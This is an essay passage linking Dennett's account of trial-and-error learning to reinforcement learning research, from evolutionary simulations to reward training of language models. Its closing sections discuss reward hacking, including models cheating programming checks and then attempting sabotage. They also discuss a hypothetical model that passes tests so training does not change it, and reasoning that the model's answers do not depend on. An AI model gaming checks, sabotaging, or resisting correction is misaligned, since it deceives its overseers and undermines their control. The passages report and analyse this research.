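Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could only learn or only evolve. They also tested creatures with fixed random networks and creatures that moved at random. Populations with both abilities survived longest, those that only learned survived almost as long, and those that only evolved did much worse.

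The original paper left out many of its settings and reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) therefore rebuilt the simulated world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, filling in the missing details themselves. They ran each condition 4,000 times and stopped every run at 2,000 steps.

| Condition | Average survival in steps | Runs that reached 2,000 steps |
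|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The ranking of the top groups agrees with Dennett's story. Creatures that learned from inherited evaluators lasted about 240 steps longer than those that could only evolve. But the creatures that could only learn lasted just 60 or so steps less than the best group, even though they inherited nothing from successful parents and so selection had not improved their evaluators. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to learn, and rather little from evolved goals.

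Learning from unselected goals helps a surprising amount. One possible reason is that a creature whose behaviour changes at all is less likely to keep walking into the same wall, losing a tenth of its health each time. Another is that some creatures get good evaluators by luck and keep the population from dying out.

The runs may also have been too short for evolution to do much. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, which is hard to explain if selection had time to work. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for more than three million steps.

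In a second set of runs, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. Creatures that both learned and evolved now survived an average of 1,277 steps, those that only learned 1,149, and those that only evolved 1,013. The ranking was the same as with networks, and adding evolution to learning helped more than before. But switching from networks to rules helped more than evolution did, and rule-based creatures that only learned outlasted network-based creatures that did both.

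Early in Ackley and Littman's long run, the genes that made the evaluator favour food stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for the initial behaviour varied. Later, the behaviour genes stayed much the same and the evaluator genes varied. Apparently the creatures at first had to learn to approach food, and their descendants then inherited the behaviour. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Selection can thus turn what ancestors learned into fixed behaviour, which Dennett's account leaves out, since its stages run from fixed behaviour to learned behaviour.

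Ackley and Littman called the other effect shielding. Good inherited behaviour can keep a creature alive even if its evaluator is bad, so selection doesn't remove the evaluator. Dennett supposed that mutants with harmful reinforcers would die out, but shielding is one way they might survive.

Evolution and learning can also conflict. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) rewarded simulated creatures only for gaining energy, and the creatures lost interest in mating, which Dennett had included with food and water among the things that reinforcers had to favour. A separate reward for mating solved the problem. Learning then kept poorly adapted creatures alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction, but it also hid their faults from selection. *Learning and evolution* (Pagliuca, 2023) reports that after three decades researchers still disagreed about when combining the two processes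 helps.

### Trying actions in a learned model

Programs that learn only from reward need a lot of practice. Park, Islam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* that some needed the equivalent of more than 200 years of play, while a rodent in a Skinner box learns within a few trials. They conclude that such programs reproduce evolution rather than operant conditioning. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the rodent starts with what it inherited from its ancestors, while the program usually starts with almost nothing. Programmers could also tolerate slow learning because a simulator can supply millions of trials at almost no cost, as Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

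A program can need fewer real trials if it learns a model of its surroundings and practises in the model. Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, stores the result of each action and replays these experiences between real steps. After one pellet, the model-free rat in the previous section valued going to the tray at 0.5 and pressing at 0. A rat that worked like Dyna could replay the press, recall that it led to the tray, and raise the value of pressing from 0 to 0.25, halfway to the tray's 0.5. More replays of both steps would bring both values close to 1.

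Such a rat could also pass a devaluation test. If it learned elsewhere that the pellets made it ill, replaying the steps would lower the value of pressing the lever before it pressed again. It would still choose by stored values, as an animal acting from habit does, so passing the test does not show that an animal is planning at the moment it acts. In a simulated maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook, a learner without replay took about 25 runs to find a nearly optimal route, while one that replayed 50 steps after each real step took about three.

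MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, comes closer to Dennett's inner environment. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without a built-in description of how moves change the board. Before each move in these games, it ran 800 simulations in its learned model. One part of the system proposed promising moves, the model predicted what would follow, and a critic scored the resulting positions. This is inner generate-and-test in the full sense, and it meets Godfrey-Smith's standard. It works because most of the proposed moves are sensible, as Simon's observation about chess players would suggest.

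MuZero's model predicts only what matters for choosing a move, such as rewards and the chance of winning, and not what the board will look like. Dennett did not require an inner environment to copy the world, and MuZero plays extremely well without such a copy.

Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, instead uses its model to generate short imagined sequences of events, and trains an actor and a critic on them. In the real environment, the actor responds without looking ahead. A version published in 2025 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, which takes a long series of steps, without any human examples. As Dennett had said of clever acts in general, anyone watching the trained system play would see no trial and error, because most of it took place earlier and in imagination.

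In both programs, selection produces the behaviour, but the model improves by predicting what comes next and correcting its errors. Being a Popperian creature therefore seems to depend on a kind of learning that Dennett's generate-and-test does not describe.

### Learning rules that nobody designed

Dennett also allowed for an animal that learns better ways of learning. David Chalmers, then at Indiana University, used simulated evolution to produce learning rules for simple neural networks. He encoded each candidate rule as a string of digits that worked like genes, and selection favoured rules that let networks learn a variety of tasks. Several successful rules evolved, including the delta rule, which engineers already knew. It changes each connection in proportion to the network's error and to the signal through that connection.

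The delta rule works by correction, not selection, but selection produced it. Its evolution is therefore a small working example of the reply Dennett could make about the dog and the bell.

In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger search in *Nature*. Many programs played video games while a separate network determined how each program changed in response to its actions and rewards. The programs also made predictions, and this network, rather than a designer, determined what they learned to predict. The search adjusted the network so that the programs using it earned more reward. The resulting learning rule did better than hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it also worked well on games not used in the search.

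This looks like Dennett's later stage, except that the search calculated how small changes to the rule would affect the programs' later rewards and moved the rule in the best direction, rather than trying changes blindly. Chalmers got useful learning rules by mutation and selection, while Oh and colleagues got theirs mainly by calculation, so selection is apparently not the only way to find such a rule. Dennett wanted to "get the teacher out of the learner". Here people did not write the learning rule themselves, but they supplied the games, the scoring and the method of search used to find it.

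### Why a general agent needs a model

MuZero and Dreamer have models because their designers included a part for one. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, whether or not anyone designed it to.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a lever gives food on 70 per cent of presses. Before pressing it ten times, a robot must commit to one of two goals, getting food at most six times or more than six times. A capable robot chooses "more than six", which has a 65 per cent chance of success. If the dividing line moves to seven, it should choose "at most seven", which has a 62 per cent chance. An observer who sees the choice switch between six and seven can infer that the robot treats the chance of food as between about 65 and 74 per cent. By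 asking similar questions about every action in every situation, the observer can reconstruct a model of the robot's world from its choices alone. The model becomes more accurate if the robot makes fewer mistakes or can handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that its rules stay the same. The agent must always be able to see which state it is in and to get from any state to any other. It must also accept new goals on request and succeed almost as often as the best possible agent would. Animals satisfy few of these conditions exactly. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that look only one step ahead, so an animal that acts from habit need not have a model of the world.

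Within its assumptions, the theorem counts against the idea that a collection of stored responses could produce fully general behaviour without any knowledge of what leads to what. This favours Tolman's view. But a follower of Skinner could object that the observer inferred the model from the robot's choices without examining its internal workings. The theorem shows that the robot has the information, but not that it uses it the way MuZero uses its model. It also doesn't specify how the agent got the information, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim that learning requires trial and error.

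### Prediction inside reward learning

In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that most successful programs now learn in the same way, through supervised learning. The system produces an answer, compares it with a target, and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. Rothschild describes this feedback as evaluative, but in the terms used earlier for the violin teacher, it is closer to instructive.

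Reward seems to provide no such target. A chess program learns after many moves that it has won or lost, but not which moves were good. Rothschild explains that a critic turns this into a prediction problem by using its later estimates as targets for its earlier ones. A program that predicts well which positions lead to a win can use those predictions to choose its moves. On this view, much of what people call learning from reward consists of learning to predict it.

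Sutton has said that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", and that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild accepts that nobody gives a squirrel the right answers. But what happens next can serve as the right answer to check the squirrel's expectation against, and the dopamine results suggest that brains use reward in this way. Rothschild asks what would follow if people learned as these programs do, but he does not claim to have shown that they do.

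Some of the consequences would support Thorndike's view that the same few laws explain learning of every kind. The same method of small corrections now trains programs to play games, recognise objects and produce images. Rothschild thinks this defeats the old objection that such simple mechanisms are too weak to account for human abilities. It does not support the sufficiency claim, because the method corrects errors rather than strengthening rewarded acts, and because it succeeds only within carefully designed structures. A network for recognising objects, for example, has to treat every small patch of an image in the same way. Deep networks trained on observations of moving bodies still do not recover Newton's laws.

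Machines that learn from reward only partly support Dennett. A game-playing program still has to try moves, and the law of effect describes how their results change its choices, but the part that evaluates moves learns by correcting its predictions. Dennett could reply that researchers found the right structures and targets by trial and error, but that selection again belongs to the learner's origins.

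Rothschild also distinguishes how a system learns from what it can do afterwards. Slow correction during training can produce a system that then works through a new problem quickly and in steps, which looks more like reasoning than conditioning. Chomsky's review argued against both the idea that speech consists of conditioned responses and the idea that a simple, general kind of learning could produce it. If Rothschild is right, Chomsky could be correct about conditioned responses but mistaken about what simple learning can produce.

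## Language models trained with reward

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually learns in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict text and gets no reward. During reward training, it writes answers and engineers reward the good ones. Pretraining is a hard case for Dennett's claim that all learning involves trial and error. Reward training leaves a record of every reward the model received, so researchers can check how much of its behaviour that record explains.

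### Learning to predict text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It calculates a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that after "Macy's is" a model gives "uptown" a probability of 0.4 and "closed" a probability of 0.1, and the text continues with "uptown". Training pushes the score of "uptown" up in proportion to 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its probability, which is 0.1 for "closed". The feedback is instructive, like that of the violin teacher who plays the correct note, because the text supplies the right token whichever token the model would have produced.

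Reward training by policy gradient uses almost the same arithmetic. If the model itself picks "uptown", training pushes each score as before, but multiplies the push by the reward minus a baseline. Predicting text is therefore equivalent to rewarding a model for a choice that somebody else made for it. Pretraining is still not a case of the law of effect, because the model tries nothing out during pretraining and so has no choices of its own for a reward to select. Bayes's rule likewise shares an equation with a process of trial and error but involves no trial and error itself.

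Dennett could reply that much trial and error lies behind the text. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and cookbooks leave out most of the dishes that nobody liked. A language model would then be an extreme kind of Gregorian creature, which gets nearly all its knowledge from what people have found out. This repeats his reply about ancestry, with human culture in place of natural selection. It has the same weakness, because the trial and error happens outside the learner. Much of what people write has also never been tested, and a model learns to predict popular errors as readily as theorems.

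### Learning from experience

In April 2025 the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay from a forthcoming book, that artificial intelligence has relied too heavily on human text. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports that they see learning from experience as the path to superhuman intelligence. They grant that imitating people has given language models a wide range of abilities, but a system that only imitates cannot discover what no person has discovered. They suggest that a system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by testing ideas against the world.

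One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then produced about 100 million more by trial and error, with a program to check them.

Silver and Sutton's argument resembles Rogers's model, in which copiers do well only while others are still testing. Their argument supports a limited version of Dennett's claim, that a learner needs trial and error to find out what nobody around it knows. It doesn't show that trial and error is needed to acquire what others already know, and it leaves open how much a system could work out by combining what different people have written.

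Experience may also be of little use without imitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a program can learn Go from scratch, but language has far too many possible actions for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and hardly any of them answer a given question. A model that began with random tokens would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making most of the model's attempts sensible, but it may also confine the model to the kinds of attempt that people have already written down. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might help models get beyond what they learned from text, and they do not reject Silver and Sutton's proposal.

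### Rewarding a group of answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer automatically and give it a reward of 1 or 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the first answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The method divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. It then uses these values to strengthen the first answer and weaken the others.

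The group's mean is the baseline, so the program doesn't need a critic. But, as in basic REINFORCE, good and bad steps in the same answer get equal credit or blame.

If all four answers are wrong, the mean is 0 and so is every difference from it, and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress that a model is therefore least likely to learn from the hardest questions, where it most needs to improve. Skinner avoided the same difficulty with his pigeon by rewarding whatever came closest to the behaviour he wanted, but a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right gives no credit for coming close.

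### Selecting old answers or creating new ones

Yue and colleagues asked whether reward training enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give right answers that it could already produce. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

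1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. With 256 attempts, it has an over 99 per cent chance of solving each at least once. If reward training raises its success rate on one problem to 80 per cent and lowers it to zero on the other, its average score on a single attempt rises from 2 to 40 per cent, but its average score with 256 attempts falls from over 99 to 50 per cent.

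Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on competition mathematics and tested it on similar problems outside the training set.

| Steps of reward training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. The model was given many attempts at 30 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Before reward training, it solved 23 of them at least once. A model trained with reward solved only 19, all of them among the 23.

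With so many attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems and found that, for most of these problems, it was sound at least once. Programming tests, where guessing rarely works, showed the same general pattern.

When a small model learned to imitate long solutions written by a stronger one, it solved more problems than before, however many attempts it was allowed. Instruction thus extended what the model could solve, which reward apparently had not done. Dennett could again point to an earlier stage of learning, because the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned partly from reward.

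Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in the ProRL study. They gave a small model much longer reward training and argued that this could substantially extend its abilities in areas where it had started out weak. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the ProRL study, then compared the original and trained models question by question, usually allowing thousands of attempts. The original model and the later of two ProRL models both solved 2,388 questions. The ProRL model also solved 48 that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved.

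Most of the 48 new successes were outside mathematics, which partly agrees with the ProRL study. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the first ProRL model succeeded in 96 per cent of single attempts, compared with 12 per cent for the original model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every example. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model succeeded in 28 per cent of single attempts and the original in 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the original solved 40 per cent of the examples and the trained model 30 per cent.

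### What counts as a new ability

A model that needs 2,000 attempts to solve a problem is of little use to anyone who doesn't already have the answer, so "old" is a doubtful description of its later success. Yue and colleagues admit that, given an astronomical number of attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would solve any problem.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that reward can create an ability by making familiar steps more reliable. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about once in 400 attempts. If reward training raises each step to 70 per cent, this rises to 0.7⁵, or about one in six. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues differ partly in how they describe the same change. Wang and colleagues treat a success rate below about 2.3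 per cent as inability, so they would count this as a new ability. Wu and colleagues would count the problem as one the model could already solve, because a model that succeeds once in 400 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 2,048.

Wang and colleagues tested their idea by rewarding models for single operations in unfamiliar kinds of algebra, one of them based on a Rubik's cube. They then tested the models on chains of two to five operations. A model's success rate on a chain was close to the product of its success rates on the steps. Some skills got worse, however, because training improves the average reward and can weaken one skill while improving another.

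Other experiments give conflicting results on whether models learn to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training, models could handle expressions of a new shape and more numbers than they had practised with. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and scored close to zero when it needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise warns that practice on separate skills may not be enough, but finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

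The difficulty of the practice problems may explain part of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reward training extended what models could solve only when the problems were slightly harder than those the models had already learned to solve.

### Where the candidates come from

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before it received any reward. They disguised arithmetic problems by replacing the numbers from 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model could work forwards or backwards on either kind, but working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second.

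Krishnamurthy and colleagues used examples to teach one group of models to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three groups got about 80 per cent of short problems right. The researchers then rewarded right answers to longer problems. The forwards models levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backwards models at about 50, but the mixed models reached 95 per cent or more. They had learned which strategy to use on which kind of problem. The models taught only one strategy never developed the other.

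This fits Staddon and Simmelhag's division between what produces behaviour and what eliminates it. In language models, imitation supplies most of the behaviour. Cai and colleagues made use of this in three rounds of training, each time showing a model worked solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond the limit of its ability, then returning to reward. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem, 226 were later solved. The gain is evidence for combining reward with instruction, but it doesn't show that reward alone can find new strategies, because the solutions came from a teacher.

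*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) provides evidence against one simple version of the selection view, that reward only makes a model favour its likeliest answers more strongly. Reward training had raised a small model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues first exaggerated the original model's preferences without reward, which brought no real gain. They then let the original model write, but used the trained model's favourite token wherever it differed from the original's. This affected only about 4 per cent of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4 per cent. Just making the original model begin with the word "Alright" produced about a third of the gain.

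Reward apparently changed a small number of the model's choices, some of which altered everything it wrote afterwards. At those points, the trained model ranked highest a token that the original model had not. The law of effect would predict this, since under that law reward strengthens whatever behaviour brought it, even if another behaviour was stronger at first.

All these experiments used fairly small models, so they don't show what much more reward training would do to the largest ones. On either view, reward training is a clear case of generate-and-test, because the model produces answers and a checker accepts or rejects them. Pretraining remains the difficulty for Dennett, since it makes the model good at producing answers without generate-and-test.

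### Does a trained model want reward?

An engineer can list every answer a model gave during reward training and the reward each one received, which nobody could do for the man who handed over his wallet. Skinner might have expected such a record to make talk of the model's aims unnecessary. AI safety researchers, who want to know how a system will behave after training, disagree about what the record implies.

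Many researchers had assumed that a system trained with reward would come to want reward, and might seize control of whatever provides it. Alex Turner objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this does not follow. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would take the reward and leave the pizza. But in policy gradient training, the reward is only a number that scales the changes made to the network after it has acted. The network can improve without representing that number or wanting more of it.

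Likewise, on Thorndike's theory, the cat does not learn to expect fish. Turner's definition also suggests an experiment rather like outcome devaluation, in which researchers separate two things that always went together in training and test which one the agent pursues.

Some critics reply that Turner confuses the aim of the training algorithm with that of the network it produces. The algorithm searches for networks that earn more reward, even if the network has some other aim or none. *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction and adds that the two processes are separate only in a system that stops learning when training ends, whereas people keep learning while they act.

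Critics also point out that a system that plans by calculating which action will bring the most reward does aim at reward. Turner accepted such a limit in 2023, when he added a note restricting his claim to model-free policy gradients. Some critics conclude that the claim no longer covers current systems, and cite language models that exploit faulty scoring as evidence that these models pursue reward.

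This conclusion is premature, because the group method is itself a policy gradient. Still, unlike Thorndike's cats, language models have learned from text what rewards and examiners are, and can reason about what a checker will accept before they answer. So a model that exploits a faulty checker might be pursuing reward, or it might have a habit of doing whatever earned reward before, and observing the exploit does not show which.

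Reading the model's written reasoning may not settle the matter either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how much the answers changed. It concludes that rewarding right answers is not enough to ensure that the answers depend on the reasoning.

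### One record, several motives

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way of comparing these possibilities. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training favours motives that lead to behaviour that gets those motives selected. A motive can be selected in this way without being a desire for reward.

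Suppose engineers reward a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. One model might want to pass the tests. Another might want power later, and pass the tests so that training doesn't change it. A third might have separate habits and preferences that happen to produce working programs. All three could write the same programs and earn the same rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris think the motives a model ends up with depend both on the selection pressures that rewards create and on which motives were likely to arise in the first place.

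The same problem came up with Dretske's bird, but it matters more here because the three models may behave very differently after training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises this point and admits that the selection model leaves out something important, the effect of an AI's reflection on what it wants. A reader of the original post asked how the selection model applies to systems that keep learning after release. Selection never stops in such systems, so a prediction about their motives would have to specify a time.

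### The same conduct with and without permission

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed how they described rewarded conduct to a model. They taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it with reward on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to pass the checks without solving the tasks. It also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by attempting sabotage and cooperating with people who had harmful aims, although nobody had rewarded it for this.

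In another version, the instructions during training described the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and received rewards for it, but its bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared.

Dennett had argued that a list of rewards does not show what a learner has learned from them. The study supports him. Both versions rewarded the same kind of conduct, and someone who knew only which acts had earned rewards could not have predicted the difference. They would also have needed to know what the model's instructions said about those acts.

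A behaviourist could answer that the instructions are part of the situation. One model learned to cheat when told it was allowed to, so the trained response doesn't appear without permission. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives this answer some support by arguing that common remedies can hide the wider bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. The answer may explain why permitted cheating doesn't lead to other bad behaviour, but not why cheating without permission should lead to sabotage, which earned no reward and looks nothing like cheating on a programming task. Cheating and sabotage both wrong the people who set the task, but recognising this similarity requires understanding the instructions.

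This does not show that the model has beliefs. In human writing, characters who cheat are often dishonest in other ways, and pretraining may have linked cheating with other dishonesty in the network. Engineers might one day describe that link without words like "believe" or "want". But their explanation would rely on what the model had learned from text before it received any reward, so the history of reward that Skinner appealed to would still not be enough to explain the behaviour.
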